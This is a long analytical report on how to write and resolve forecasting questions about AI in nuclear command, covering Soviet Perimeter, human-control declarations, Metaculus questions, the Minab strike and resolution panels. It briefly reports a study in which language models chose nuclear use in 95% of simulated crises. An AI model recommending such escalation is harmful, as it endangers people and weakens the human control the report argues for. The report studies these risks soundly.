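The obvious test case is Perimeter, or the "dead hand", which the Soviet Union built late in the Cold War. Soviet leaders feared that an American strike on Moscow would kill everyone able to order retaliation. According to Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, someone would activate the system during a nuclear crisis, and if a command centre outside Moscow then lost contact with the Kremlin, a machine would check the atmosphere for signs of a nuclear explosion. If it found them, the surviving missiles would launch.

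By that account, the leader has delegated the launch to a machine in advance. But War on the Rocks says that past automated nuclear systems "always featured direct human oversight". If that means officers had to give the final order after the machine had done its checks, the leader delegated the decision to those officers. So whether Perimeter could launch automatically depends on who was in the command centre and what they had to do, which outsiders know only from conflicting accounts.

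Perimeter isn't AI in the modern sense on either account. Reader Supported News calls it so simple that it "barely qualified as algorithmic", and a definition of AI as software that learns from data would exclude it. Someone writing a question about AI-controlled launch systems could ignore Perimeter, but a question about automated launch systems might resolve Yes on the day it opened, or start a long argument about how the Soviets staffed Perimeter.

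A question about a system like Perimeter can also resolve Yes without the danger having increased. A leader who trusts that retaliation will follow his death has less reason to fire on an uncertain warning. McGuire says Russia built an automated system because its leaders trusted their officers less than American leaders do, and that such a system might be preferable for them. The danger is that the machine could be wrong about the explosion and the silence from the Kremlin at the same time, with nobody left willing to overrule it.

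### A president with eight minutes

Suppose a president has eight minutes to respond to a warning. An AI system reports with 94% confidence that an attack is under way and recommends a strike on the enemy's missile fields. The president agrees after ninety seconds.

A launch that a human approved wasn't automated. Some people will object that the president may have been a rubber stamp, and they have a point. A question could require a minimum time for thought, say ten minutes, before a launch counts as a human decision. But a missile from a submarine close to shore leaves almost no time whether or not AI is involved, so this rule would count a launch as automated even if the president had relied on ordinary radar.

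A causal test works better here, with the judge asking whether the president would probably have launched without the AI system's warning and recommendation. In Tao's experiment, most people who launched with the reliable AI aid probably would not have launched without it. A launch can therefore be AI-caused without being automated, so the two questions should stay separate.

The quality of the recommendation also matters. AI Frontiers cites a study from King's College London in which language models used nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. Vaddi replied on the podcast that some war games are contrived, and that a game about restoring peace after nuclear use needs someone to use the weapons first. The figure is weak evidence of how often a warning system would recommend a strike in a real crisis, but it is a good reason not to assume that the system would be more cautious than a person.

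Faster analysis might not give the president more time. Some participants in the 2025 workshop expected that a quick answer from a machine would encourage a quick decision.

### Two Metaculus questions about declarations

Questions about promises avoid most of these difficulties. Metaculus' *By 2024, will the next Nuclear Posture Review explicitly affirm that decisions* (2021) asked whether the main statement of American nuclear policy would say that only humans may decide to authorize nuclear use. The question opened on November 11, 2021, drew a 78% forecast from 41 people, and resolved Yes on October 27, 2022, the day the Pentagon released the review.

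The review promised to keep "a human in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. That isn't strictly what the question asked, because a president who approves a machine's proposal is in the loop, but someone could say that the machine partly made the decision. Yes was still the sensible resolution, since few readers would have thought that the review allowed a machine to decide. The question's writer could have avoided this argument by listing "human in the loop" as an acceptable phrase.

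In the companion question, Metaculus asked whether Russia would clearly and publicly affirm by 2024 that decisions to authorize nuclear use must be for humans alone. The 79 forecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the question resolved No. The word "clearly" could have made the question hard to resolve if a Russian diplomat had said something vague at a conference, but forecasters evidently thought Russia was nowhere near making such a statement.

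These two results show that forecasters had a good sense of what the two governments were willing to say, but the results don't show much about AI itself. McGuire recalls suggesting the American commitment at the White House in mid-2021, when Pentagon officials found it odd because nobody was planning to let AI make such decisions. He says it got into the review almost because officials had bigger things to worry about. So a 78% forecast about an important-sounding policy was partly a forecast of whether drafters would keep one sentence describing what the military already intended to do.

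### Official positions since 2022

More promises have followed, and they cover different things.

| Text | Who made the promise or demand | What humans must control |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | United States | Actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions |
| Joint document, 2022 | France, United Kingdom, United States | Actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions |
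| Leaders' statement, November 2024 | China, United States | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| UN resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Most UN members, but no nuclear-armed state | The whole of nuclear command, control and communications |
| Treaty conference declaration, December 2026 | 75 states that have renounced nuclear weapons | Nuclear weapons in general |

Presidents Biden and Xi made their statement on November 16, 2024, at a meeting in Lima. It is narrower than the American promise of 2022 because it covers only the decision, not the information that leads to it. Under the Lima wording, an AI system could run the entire warning process as long as a person made the final choice. Vaddi, whose White House job covered arms control, describes the statement as the same sentence in two governments' accounts of a meeting rather than an agreement, but he still counts it as a win. According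 to the 2025 workshop, four of the five major nuclear powers, all except Russia, had made statements of this kind.

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) goes furthest, demanding human control and oversight over all nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. It also urges nuclear-weapon states that have not done so to publish doctrines saying that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) gives the final vote as 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports an earlier committee vote of 115 to 8, also with 44 abstentions, so a question about "the UN vote" would need to specify which one. According to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), every nuclear-weapon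 state voted against the resolution or abstained. The Assembly put the subject on the agenda for its next session, so forecasters can expect more votes.

The United States voted against the resolution but didn't withdraw its promise, so someone who looked only at the vote would have got American policy wrong. In 2026 a Pentagon spokesperson, whom Vaddi cites, said that a human must still be in the loop for any decision to use nuclear weapons.

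On December 4, 2026, at a UN conference, the parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed countries to keep their weapons under human control. All nine of those countries boycotted the conference, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

National law is less clear. Vaddi says that Congress used the annual defence act to encourage AI in supporting roles, such as combining data from sensors, while restating that humans must take positive action to carry out a nuclear decision. In his reading, that could require both the president and a local commander to be in the loop. The John Quincy Adams Society (2025) describes a bill from Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu that would go further and require human oversight of every process that informs or executes a launch, but the bill is not law.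 A question such as "Will US law require a human to decide on nuclear use by 2028?" would lead to disputes over whether the defence act already does. The writer should say whether a statement of policy is enough or the law has to forbid something.

### What a promise is worth as evidence

Declaration questions are easy to resolve because the evidence is a public document. The judge doesn't need a security clearance and doesn't have to work out what would have happened otherwise. The Metaculus checklist warns writers against questions that depend on officials' choice of words, but a declaration question is about the wording itself.

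Readers may learn little about a state's weapons from whether it signs a promise of human control over nuclear launch. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 5% chance that a certain state is secretly building an automated launch system. She guesses that the state would sign with 50% probability if it had no such system and with 40% probability if it did, since nobody could catch it cheating. If the state signs, her estimate should fall to about 4%. If it refuses, her estimate should rise to about 6%. These inputs are invented, but the result will be similar whenever states with and without such systems are about equally likely to sign. The behaviour of the nuclear states at the UN suggests that those without such systems often refuse, for reasons unrelated to automation.

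A government can also keep its promise while its practice changes. In April 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology asked more than 60 officials and specialists to work through hypothetical futures. The institute's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* describes one in which states publicly forbid AI from controlling launches, but each defines "critical function" in its own way, and AI gradually enters nuclear command through intelligence filtering and cyber defence. The scenario is hypothetical, but the American, British and French promises all depend on the word "critical", and none of the three governments has to accept another's reading of it.

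Even if everyone kept these promises, most of the risk in the false-alarm cases would remain. As War on the Rocks argues, keeping machines from taking over the weapons barely lowers the risk of an unintended launch. Petrov's superiors could have kept every promise in the table and still launched because their satellites mistook sunlight on clouds for missiles.

### Where AI is entering nuclear command

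Nuclear command already uses some AI, mainly in early warning and signals processing, according to the 2025 workshop. The workshop report says that the United States uses "classic AI", meaning programs that follow human-written rules, to combine warning data from several command centres, and that it is probably exploring machine learning. Much of the American system is too old to run modern AI. The system includes more than 200 programmes, so "AI in NC3" could refer to anything from a maintenance schedule to a launch order.

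American officials now describe AI in stronger terms. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, called AI and machine learning "integral" to its mission because they help to analyse huge streams of data, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). Three months later, *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) said that AI in nuclear operations was clearly a lower priority at the Pentagon than uses such as planning and intelligence analysis, though work continued in areas such as the cybersecurity of nuclear command. Both accounts can be true, since Strategic Command does a lot of analysis that is far removed from a launch order. The commander also has an incentive to sound enthusiastic, because the department wants an "AI-first" workforce.

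Participants at a second expert meeting, in February 2026, listed eight areas where AI could enter the nuclear enterprise: research, situation monitoring, decision-making, planning, communications, maintenance, force management and force direction (Federation of American Scientists, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks*, 2026). Uses in force direction range from more resilient communications to a fully automated launch authority. Participants saw relatively little risk in research and extreme risk in decision support.

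The reports from the two meetings are in some tension over early warning. The 2025 report includes it among the low-stakes uses, at least for older rule-based software, while the 2026 report says that using AI to combine warning data could raise the risk of accidental error. The later view seems closer to the historical record, because the best-known false alarms began with warning data. Human review is a much weaker safeguard for a missile warning than for a maintenance schedule, because there is far less time to check the output.

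McGuire is impatient with people who want no AI anywhere in nuclear command. He thinks AI will greatly improve warning and detection, and that it should be kept out of only the decision to use the weapons. Daryl Kimball, speaking for the Arms Control Association, worries that the speed AI allows will weaken human oversight of both that decision and the plans behind it. They disagree about how much a president decides when machines have selected the evidence and drafted the options.

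Questions about AI in nuclear command work better when they name a function and a technique. "Will the United States use AI in nuclear command by 2028?" would already resolve Yes under the definition that the 2025 workshop borrowed from a national commission, which covers any computer doing tasks that traditionally required human intelligence. "Will the United States say publicly that it uses machine learning to classify possible missile launches?" names both and is still worth asking.

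### Forecasts of a moratorium

The 2024 survey by Williams and colleagues included a policy under which nuclear-armed states would adopt a shared framework for assessing the risks of AI in NC3 and a moratorium on high-risk uses. Participants estimated how much the policy would change the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 and how likely governments were to decide on it within about three years.

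The median expert gave a relative risk of 0.8, meaning the chance of catastrophe would be 80% of what it would otherwise be. The median superforecaster gave 0.93. The table shows these as reductions, next to the survey's two most popular policies. Failsafe reviews are national reviews that look for ways a weapon could be used by accident or mistake.

| Policy | Risk reduction, experts | Risk reduction, superforecasters | Chance of adoption, experts | Chance of adoption, superforecasters |
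|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis communications network | 25% | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| Failsafe reviews | 20% | 10% | 15% | 7% |
| AI framework and moratorium | 20% | 7% | 20% | 9% |

Applying the AI policy's estimated effect to the median forecasts of catastrophe would lower the experts' figure from 5% to about 4% and the superforecasters' from 1% to 0.93%. The experts thought the policy would help as much as failsafe reviews and was more likely to happen, though participants as a group preferred the reviews.

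The survey doesn't show that experts attribute a fifth of nuclear risk to AI. The share could be higher, because the policy would leave lower-risk uses alone and some states might cheat. It could also be lower, because the estimates were conditional on adoption. A forecaster who imagines Russia, the United States and North Korea all signing a moratorium is imagining a friendlier world, and some of the estimated reduction in risk may come from those better relations.

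"High-risk" would also need a definition before anyone could say whether the moratorium was in force. A moratorium that covered early warning would be far more ambitious than one that covered only launch authority, which most governments say they don't want to automate anyway. Since the survey, the Lima statement has made some kind of agreement look more plausible, but the UN vote seems to be stronger evidence against one, because no nuclear-armed state supported the resolution even though it didn't include a moratorium.

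### Three finished questions

The question about an actual launch needs the most careful definition of a human decision:

*Will a nuclear weapon launch without a human decision between 2027 and 2029?*

*Resolves Yes if, between January 1, 2027 and December 31, 2029 (UTC), an automatic system sent a nuclear weapon to attack a target, and no human had ordered or approved the attack in the previous 24 hours. An order to use a group of weapons covers every weapon in the group, unless someone with the authority had cancelled it. A person who accepts a machine's recommendation has approved the attack, however quickly. Switching on a system that attacks if certain conditions arise is not an order or approval, and neither is failing to stop an attack. A launch caused only by an electrical fault or a maintenance error does not count. The weapon does not have to explode. The facts must be public by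 December 31, 2031, through an official document, a named official, or two major news organisations with separate sources. A government's own account of its launch is not enough by itself. Otherwise the question resolves No.*

The question doesn't require AI, because most people who fear an automated launch would fear one by older software too. It requires an attack, not just a launch, because of weapons such as Poseidon, Russia's uncrewed nuclear torpedo. An officer who sends one to destroy a port has ordered the attack, but if an officer sends a weapon out on patrol and it later selects a port, no human has ordered that attack. A Perimeter launch would count if no officer made the last decision, even in retaliation for a real strike on Moscow. A writer who cares only about machines starting a nuclear war should add the condition that no state had already used a nuclear weapon in the conflict.

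The question about fielded systems has to deal with secrecy and with Perimeter:

*Will the public learn by the end of 2031 that a state had a system able to launch nuclear weapons without a human decision?*

*Resolves Yes if, on any day between January 1, 2027 and December 31, 2029, China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States had in service a system that, once switched on, could send a nuclear weapon to attack a target without a human ordering or approving the attack at the time. It counts even if someone could have stopped the attack, and even if nobody ever switched the system on. Systems that only warn, recommend or carry human orders do not count. Russia's Perimeter counts only if Russia has added software that learned its behaviour from data and that judges whether the conditions for a launch exist, with no human decision afterwards.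 The evidence must be public by December 31, 2031, and must come from the state's own documents or officials, or from at least two people who worked on the system and whose accounts a major news organisation has checked. An accusation by another government is not enough. Otherwise the question resolves No.*

The headline uses the word "learn" because the forecast is mostly about disclosure. If there is a 4% chance that some state has such a system and a 10% chance that the evidence comes out in time, the right forecast is 0.4%. Someone who sees 0.4% without this explanation will think the danger is a tenth of what the forecaster thinks it is. With the Perimeter clause, the judge doesn't have to decide what Soviet officers had to do in the 1980s, but the question still covers the change that would worry people most.

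The declaration question can be much shorter:

*Will Russia promise by the end of 2028 to keep humans in control of nuclear use?*

*Resolves Yes if, between January 1, 2027 and December 31, 2028 (UTC), Russia's president, government, foreign ministry or defence ministry published or signed a text saying that humans will make, approve or keep control over any decision to use Russia's nuclear weapons. "Human in the loop" is enough if the text applies it to that decision. A vote at the UN, an appeal to other states or a remark in an interview is not enough. If translations differ, the official Russian text decides. It does not matter whether Russia keeps the promise.*

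A promise like the one Biden and Xi made, the weakest in use, is enough for a Yes, so the answer doesn't depend on whether Russia mentions the information behind a decision. The same wording would work for India, Israel, North Korea or Pakistan if you changed the country and ministries. The last sentence of the criteria is for readers as much as for the judge, since Russia could sign such a text and leave Perimeter running.

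## Deciding what evidence counts and who judges it

A question resolves on what people can show by a certain date. A forecaster therefore needs the chance that the event happens, the chance that the public learns of it in time (the disclosure probability), and the chance of a false Yes:

P(Yes) = P(event) × P(disclosure, given the event) + P(no event) × P(false Yes, given no event)

The last term is usually tiny and easy to forget, but it matters here because the chance of a nuclear incident is also tiny. Suppose there is a 1% chance of an AI-caused nuclear alert in some period, and a 40% chance that the public would hear about it before the question closes. If there is no such alert, there is still a 0.3% chance that respectable newspapers report one. The right forecast is then about 0.7%, and more than two in five Yes resolutions would be mistakes.

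### Neural networks in American and Chinese nuclear command

*Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (Wehsener, Walker and colleagues, 2022) describes a question that the Institute for Security and Technology and Metaculus put to Metaculus' "Pro Forecasters" in 2022. These forecasters' records place them in the top 2% on the site. The question was whether the United States or China would build an artificial neural network into its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems by January 1, 2028. The judge would decide using the credible reports that are public on January 1, 2038.

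To count, the network had to be an "essential component" of planning or optimising missile trajectories, of selecting, prioritising or optimising targets, or of signal processing (de-noising, modulation or anti-jamming). It counted even if an older system worked alongside it or checked its output. AI in wargaming simulations didn't count.

The list omits classifying possible missile launches, the use that matters most for false alarms. A judge might count a network that does this as de-noising, but forecasters could reasonably disagree.

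The median forecast was 20% for the United States and 15% for China, but the forecasters thought China was more likely to integrate neural networks, because its government has made AI a priority and has fewer old systems in the way. The table below shows why China's forecast was still lower, using one forecaster's numbers. The first two rows are that person's estimates, and the other two follow from them if there is no chance of a false Yes.

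| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Integration by 2028 | 60% | 70% |
| Public learns of it by 2038, if it happened | 35% | 15% |
| Chance of a Yes | 21% | 10.5% |
| Chance that integration happened anyway, if the question resolves No | 49% | 66% |

The more likely event received a forecast half as high as the less likely one. Ranking the two countries' progress by the published medians would probably put them in the wrong order. A No resolution in 2038 would also be weak evidence, especially for China, where it should lower this forecaster's probability only from 70% to 66%.

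Readers can't recover the chance of integration from the medians alone. Dividing China's 15% median by this forecaster's 15% for disclosure gives an absurd 100%, because other forecasters expected China to be more open or had different views about integration. Survey organisers can avoid the problem by asking for estimates of both integration and disclosure, and publishing both.

Secrecy affected other questions in the same set. The forecasters gave an 8% chance that China would test a nuclear weapon by 2028, but generally believed the true chance was higher and that the public might never learn of a test. Some also suspected that both countries had already fielded armed uncrewed ships, although no public report confirmed it.

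### A deadline for the event and a deadline for the evidence

The ten years between 2028 and 2038 allow time for evidence to come out. If a question has a single deadline for both the event and the evidence, the public has much less time to learn about an event in the last week than one in the first.

Suppose the public has a 5% chance each year of learning about a secret event, and the event is equally likely to happen at any point in a three-year window. If the evidence is due on the last day of the window, the chance that the public learns of the event in time is about 7%. Extending the deadline by two years raises that to about 16%, and extending it by ten years raises it to nearly 45%. The real rate won't be constant, since some false alarms became public within days and others took a decade or more, but a short extension won't help much with secret events.

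With a long extension, though, a forecaster who answered the NC3 question in 2022 may wait 16 years for a No, and the people who run the question may have moved on by then. The writer can run two copies of the question with the same event deadline, one that accepts evidence for a year after the deadline and one that accepts it for ten. The first gives earlier feedback, and the second is more likely to resolve correctly. The difference between the two forecasts shows how likely forecasters think it is that the deciding evidence will come out after the first copy stops accepting it but before the second does.

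More time doesn't help if nobody collects the evidence. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told Newsweek that militaries can't tell whether AI tools make things better or worse unless they assess the effects afterwards. If a warning centre never compares its new software with its old software, it will have no evidence of the software's effect to release in 2038.

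### What happens when the evidence is missing

If nobody can establish what happened by the evidence deadline, the rules can resolve the question No or annul it. Annulment makes the forecast conditional on the facts being established by that deadline, although it sounds fairer than a No.

The forecaster who gives a 70% chance of Chinese integration and a 15% chance of disclosure might also think that, if China had not integrated a network, there would be a 5% chance of good evidence that it hadn't. Then there is a 10.5% chance that the evidence shows integration, a 1.5% chance that it shows the absence of integration, and an 88% chance that it shows neither. If the question resolves No by default, the right forecast is 10.5%. If it is annulled when the evidence shows neither, only the other 12% of cases count, so the right forecast is 87.5%. The forecaster could honestly publish either number,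 depending on the rule, while still believing that integration is 70% likely.

No is a better default than annulment for questions about secret events, because evidence that an event happened is much more likely to surface than proof that it didn't. Annulment makes sense when the question itself fails, such as when a source named in the question closes down.

A writer can also presume something about the event until evidence shows otherwise. Another question in the 2022 set was whether China would abandon its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. A Chinese first strike would count as abandoning it unless strong evidence showed that the strike wasn't deliberate. The writers used Barrett and colleagues' definition of "deliberate", which requires the attacker to act on accurate information.

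If Chinese warning software reported an attack that wasn't happening and leaders fired back, the strike would not be deliberate under the definition. But the question would count it as deliberate until someone produced strong evidence of the false warning, and China's military would hold that evidence. A question about nuclear policy could therefore resolve Yes because of a software error. Presuming a strike is deliberate still makes sense for that question, since otherwise any government could avoid a Yes by calling its strike a mistake, but it would be a bad choice for a question about AI's role.

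### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, conventional American missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the dead at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Nine months later, people still disagreed about whether AI caused the strike, even though it left missile wreckage and a ruined school in plain view, which a nuclear false alarm would not.

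American forces were certainly using an AI-enabled system that day. The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, it combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, and suggested how to carry out strikes.

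The first detailed account of the cause, Albergotti's (2026) *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former officers and people familiar with the bombing campaign. They said that the site, a Revolutionary Guard compound, had probably been on a target list that analysts built up over decades, and that people had failed to notice the school. They thought AI was unlikely to make such an error, because a web search could have found the school. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report with a similar emphasis. According to that report, an analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but nobody saw the note, and the military's systems didn't share data with each other.

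In September, Bloomberg published an investigation that gave AI a larger role. Shrivastav's *Minab School Strike* lists its findings as outdated intelligence, reliance on AI, a rushed targeting process and deep cuts to the teams that protect civilians. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human made the final decision.

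The companies involved haven't settled whether AI contributed to the strike. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's Claude model was reportedly part of Maven, but The Next Web reported in June that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

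The Pentagon could probably settle much of this, but as of November 26 it had not published the findings of its investigation. In March, US Central Command cited the investigation when it declined to say whether AI had a role (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Bloomberg reported that the inquiry had been almost complete for months, and that advisers to the Defense Secretary had told staff to hold it until after the November 3 elections (covered in Crust News, 2026, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*).

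Suppose a forecasting site had asked whether AI caused or contributed to the strike. Here is how three criteria would have resolved on two dates:

| Criterion | March 31, 2026 | November 26, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The US government publishes a finding that an AI system contributed | No | No |
| Major news organisations, citing officials, report that an AI system contributed | Unclear, since accounts conflicted | Yes |
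| A panel finds that the strike would probably not have happened without the AI system | Probably No | Probably No, with less confidence |

The first criterion depends on when the Pentagon chooses to publish. If a question closes in December and the Pentagon publishes a report in January that criticises the use of Maven, the question will have wrongly resolved No because of the election calendar, on the same facts that would give a Yes in January.

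The press criterion resolves Yes, but on weaker evidence than the number of articles suggests, because Shrivastav's article and a newsletter that Erfan (2026) headlined "Pentagon Blames AI" both rely on Bloomberg. The newsletter's text lists AI as one of several causes and says that the Pentagon review is unreleased. A judge who counted headlines would have recorded an official finding that doesn't exist. A rule that requires two organisations with separate sources is much better, but the judge then has to find out whether the second newspaper spoke to officials itself or repeated the first newspaper's report.

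To apply the but-for criterion, a panel would have to imagine the first day of the war without Maven. American records listed the school's location as a fixed military site. Planners would probably still have wanted to hit it early, and their records would have been just as old. But without Maven they could hardly have struck 1,000 targets in a day, and a shorter list might have left out this site or given someone an hour to check a recent photograph. Panel members who put the chance that AI made the difference at 40% should all vote No, even though that is a substantial chance.

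Sources disagreed even on the simplest fact, the number of deaths. In March, the Philadelphia Inquirer reported at least 175, while a UN mission later counted 157. A question with a threshold of 160 deaths would have resolved Yes if judged in March, but No if judged after the UN count.

The facts also came out at different speeds. The public knew within hours that something had hit the school. American responsibility became public in less than two weeks, when officials described the military's preliminary findings to reporters (The Intercept, *Pentagon Report*, 2026). AI's role was still in dispute after nine months. For a nuclear incident, a forecaster should therefore split the disclosure probability into the chance that the public learns of the incident and the chance that it then learns the cause, including any role AI played. If the first is 40% and the second is 30%, the disclosure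 probability is 12%.

### When governments disagree

IBTimes UK's *US at Fault for Bombing Iran School* reports that Iran blamed the United States and Israel for the strike and called it deliberate, while both governments denied involvement. President Trump blamed Iran. A rule that accepted the attacker's account would have identified the wrong country. Accepting the victim's account instead would have corrected that, but it would also have meant accepting Iran's claim that the attack was deliberate, which the later evidence doesn't support.

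A better test is whether a statement goes against the interests of the government that makes it. American officials who told reporters that their own side had fired the missile were admitting something embarrassing, so their account deserves a lot of weight. Press TV's *How US-Israeli war machine used AI and flawed intelligence* (2026) blamed American technology, and Iran's state broadcaster had a strong motive to do so. The article resembles Bloomberg's findings in several respects but doesn't independently confirm them, because Iran had no access to the Pentagon's records and could read American newspapers.

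As with an automated launch, a government may blame its software to protect its generals. An admission that the software failed is therefore strong evidence that the incident happened and much weaker evidence about the cause. A clause for nuclear questions could read:

*A government's account of an incident involving its own forces is enough to show that the incident happened. Its claim that AI was or was not responsible needs support from technical records, or from people who operated the system and do not speak for the government. A rival government's accusation is not enough for either.*

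Sometimes no such rule helps. In 2020 Indian and Chinese soldiers fought in the Galwan Valley, on their disputed border, and 20 Indian soldiers died. The 2022 forecasters wanted to use the clash as a precedent for a question about Chinese military action in contested territory, which required five deaths and an incursion by Chinese troops. The clash met the death threshold, but the forecasters argued at length about where the fighting took place and whether Chinese troops had crossed the border. If forecasters can't classify a two-year-old event as Yes or No, the judge of a new one will probably struggle too.

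### Panels and resolution councils

When documents can't settle a question, its writer can have people decide the answer. The 2022 tournament's nuclear question, for example, goes to a panel of experts if reasonable people disagree about whether the catastrophe occurred. The wording doesn't specify who the experts are or how sure they must be.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere has proposed a more permanent body, a "resolution council", which would give subjective judgements on questions that have no other source. Many of the questions in Sempere's *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list commissioned by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, are about what the council will estimate at a later date. One is about how much the Chinese government will spend on training AI models by 2040. Sempere expects that China won't disclose the figure, so the council would make its best guess in good faith.

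An earlier body, the AI Forecasting Resolution Council, offered to do this for any forecasting platform. Its online form asks for one request per question, and the council said it would reply within a week about whether it could take the question.

Sempere also points out that such a council might know no more than the forecasters, which is its main weakness. He was discussing a question on AI takeover risk, but the problem applies equally to a secret warning system. Five experts who have read the same press reports as everyone else can add only their opinions. A council is worth having when it can gather evidence that forecasters lack, for example by interviewing former operators, or when the facts are known and someone has to decide whether a word like "probably" fits them.

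A panel judging AI's role in nuclear incidents needs someone who has worked in a warning centre, someone who understands machine learning, and an accident investigator, who will be used to working out what would have happened under different circumstances. The panel shouldn't be all American if it may have to judge a Chinese or Russian alarm. A question that closes in 2031 also needs substitute panelists, because members may retire or die before then.

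Panel members with security clearances can be useful, but one who knows from classified files that an AI system set off an alert can't say so, and even a Yes vote might reveal a secret. The rules should tell members to base their votes only on public evidence, and to step aside if they can't.

The panel should decide only whether the facts meet the criteria, not whether the criteria are good. Otherwise, a panel that dislikes the but-for test may quietly replace it with a contribution test after forecasters have spent four years answering the original question. To limit costs, the panel should meet only if a candidate event has become public. If five members each spend 20 hours at $150 an hour, a decision costs $15,000, so a 10% chance that the panel ever has to meet gives an expected cost of $1,500.

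**Standard of proof.** Suppose ten serious false alarms become public, and AI caused two of them. A panel that votes Yes whenever AI was more likely than not the cause might catch 80% of the real cases and wrongly accept 10% of the others. It would vote Yes 2.4 times on average, and a third of those votes would be wrong. A panel that demands clear proof might catch half of the real cases and wrongly accept 2% of the others. It would vote Yes about 1.2 times on average, and about a seventh of those votes would be wrong.

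The looser standard is better for estimating how common AI-caused alarms are, because its errors partly cancel and the total comes closer to the truth. If a Yes will be used as proof in an argument about a particular country or company, the stricter standard is better.

Panel members may be biased. Former officers may be reluctant to blame their old service, and campaigners against nuclear weapons may be too willing to blame it. Companies can also have a stake in the verdict. Palantir now presents itself to Washington as a protector of civilians, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026), and a verdict on Minab would help or hurt that pitch. Members should declare such ties and not bet on the question.

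Panel members may also make the same mistakes because they read the same sources. If five members each have a 70% chance of being right and reach their views independently, a majority vote is right about 84% of the time. If all five rely on the same Bloomberg article, the panel may do no better than a single member. Having members vote in writing before any discussion helps a little, and so does assigning each member different evidence to check.

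Naming the panel in advance lets forecasters study its members, so they end up partly forecasting how those five people will judge. Naming it afterwards is worse, because the organisers can pick people who will give the answer they want. One way to limit these problems is to have the panel judge a few past or imaginary cases before the question opens, then publish its votes and reasons. Minab would be a good case, as would the 1983 false alarm, judged once with the old software and once with a neural network in its place. Forecasters who have read those decisions can spend less time guessing what the panel thinks "probably" means.

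The writer can put all this in a short clause:

*If a candidate event is public by the evidence deadline and the administrators cannot settle it from the sources above, a panel of five will decide by majority. The members and two substitutes are named below, with their interests and their decisions on three practice cases. Each member votes Yes if public evidence makes it more likely than not that every condition holds. The panel may not change the conditions. It will publish its reasons.*

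### AI incident databases as sources

Using a database would probably take less work than convening a panel, because someone else has already collected and classified the events. But the entry rules don't suit a but-for question in either of two public databases, the OECD's incident monitor and the separate AI Incident Database, which people add to by submitting news reports.

The OECD's definition of an AI incident covers events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to harm. If harm could plausibly have followed but didn't, the OECD calls the event a hazard. The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms and near harms in which an AI system is implicated. Accepting allegations makes sense for a project meant to catch problems early.

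Minab fits both definitions based on press reports alone, whatever the Pentagon finds. A false alarm that an officer dismissed would probably be a hazard under the OECD's definition and might be a near harm in the other database, so a question about "AI incidents" could resolve differently depending on which database the writer named. Both rely largely on news reports, so an alarm that no journalist has heard of won't appear in either. Using one of them to resolve a question doesn't make disclosure more likely.

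Definitions on someone else's website can also change, which is a problem because Metaculus wants everyone to understand, before and after the event, which outcomes count. The 2022 question on Chinese nuclear tests dealt with this by relying on the Arms Control Association's tally of tests, but letting Metaculus make the decision if the Association's criteria differed from the question's. The same arrangement would work with an incident database.

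Databases are more useful for finding candidate events. A question's administrators could search both once a year for entries that mention nuclear forces or missile warning, then apply the question's own causal test to each event they find. Finding no entries would not be a reason to resolve the question No early.

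## Getting useful forecasts about events that almost never happen

Even if carefully worded, the question about a nuclear launch without a human decision will almost certainly resolve No, and a forecaster who gave it 1% will then look about as good as one who gave it 0.1%. But the difference matters a great deal for long-term planning. Over fifty years, a 1% annual chance adds up to about a 39% chance of at least one launch, and a 0.1% annual chance to about 5%.

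### How little a score reveals

Forecasting sites mostly use one of two scores. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with Yes counted as 1 and No as 0, so lower is better. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so higher is better. Both are "proper" scores, meaning that forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe.

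If the true chance is p and the forecast is q, the expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first part, p(1 − p), is unavoidable. The second part is the penalty for being wrong. With a true chance of 0.1% and a forecast of 1%, it is 0.009², or about 0.00008. Forecasting 50.9% when the true chance is 50% gets the same penalty, although most people would call that error trivial and the nuclear forecast is wrong by a factor of ten. For a similar reason, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) criticize Brier scores in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* for putting too much emphasis on questions about common events.

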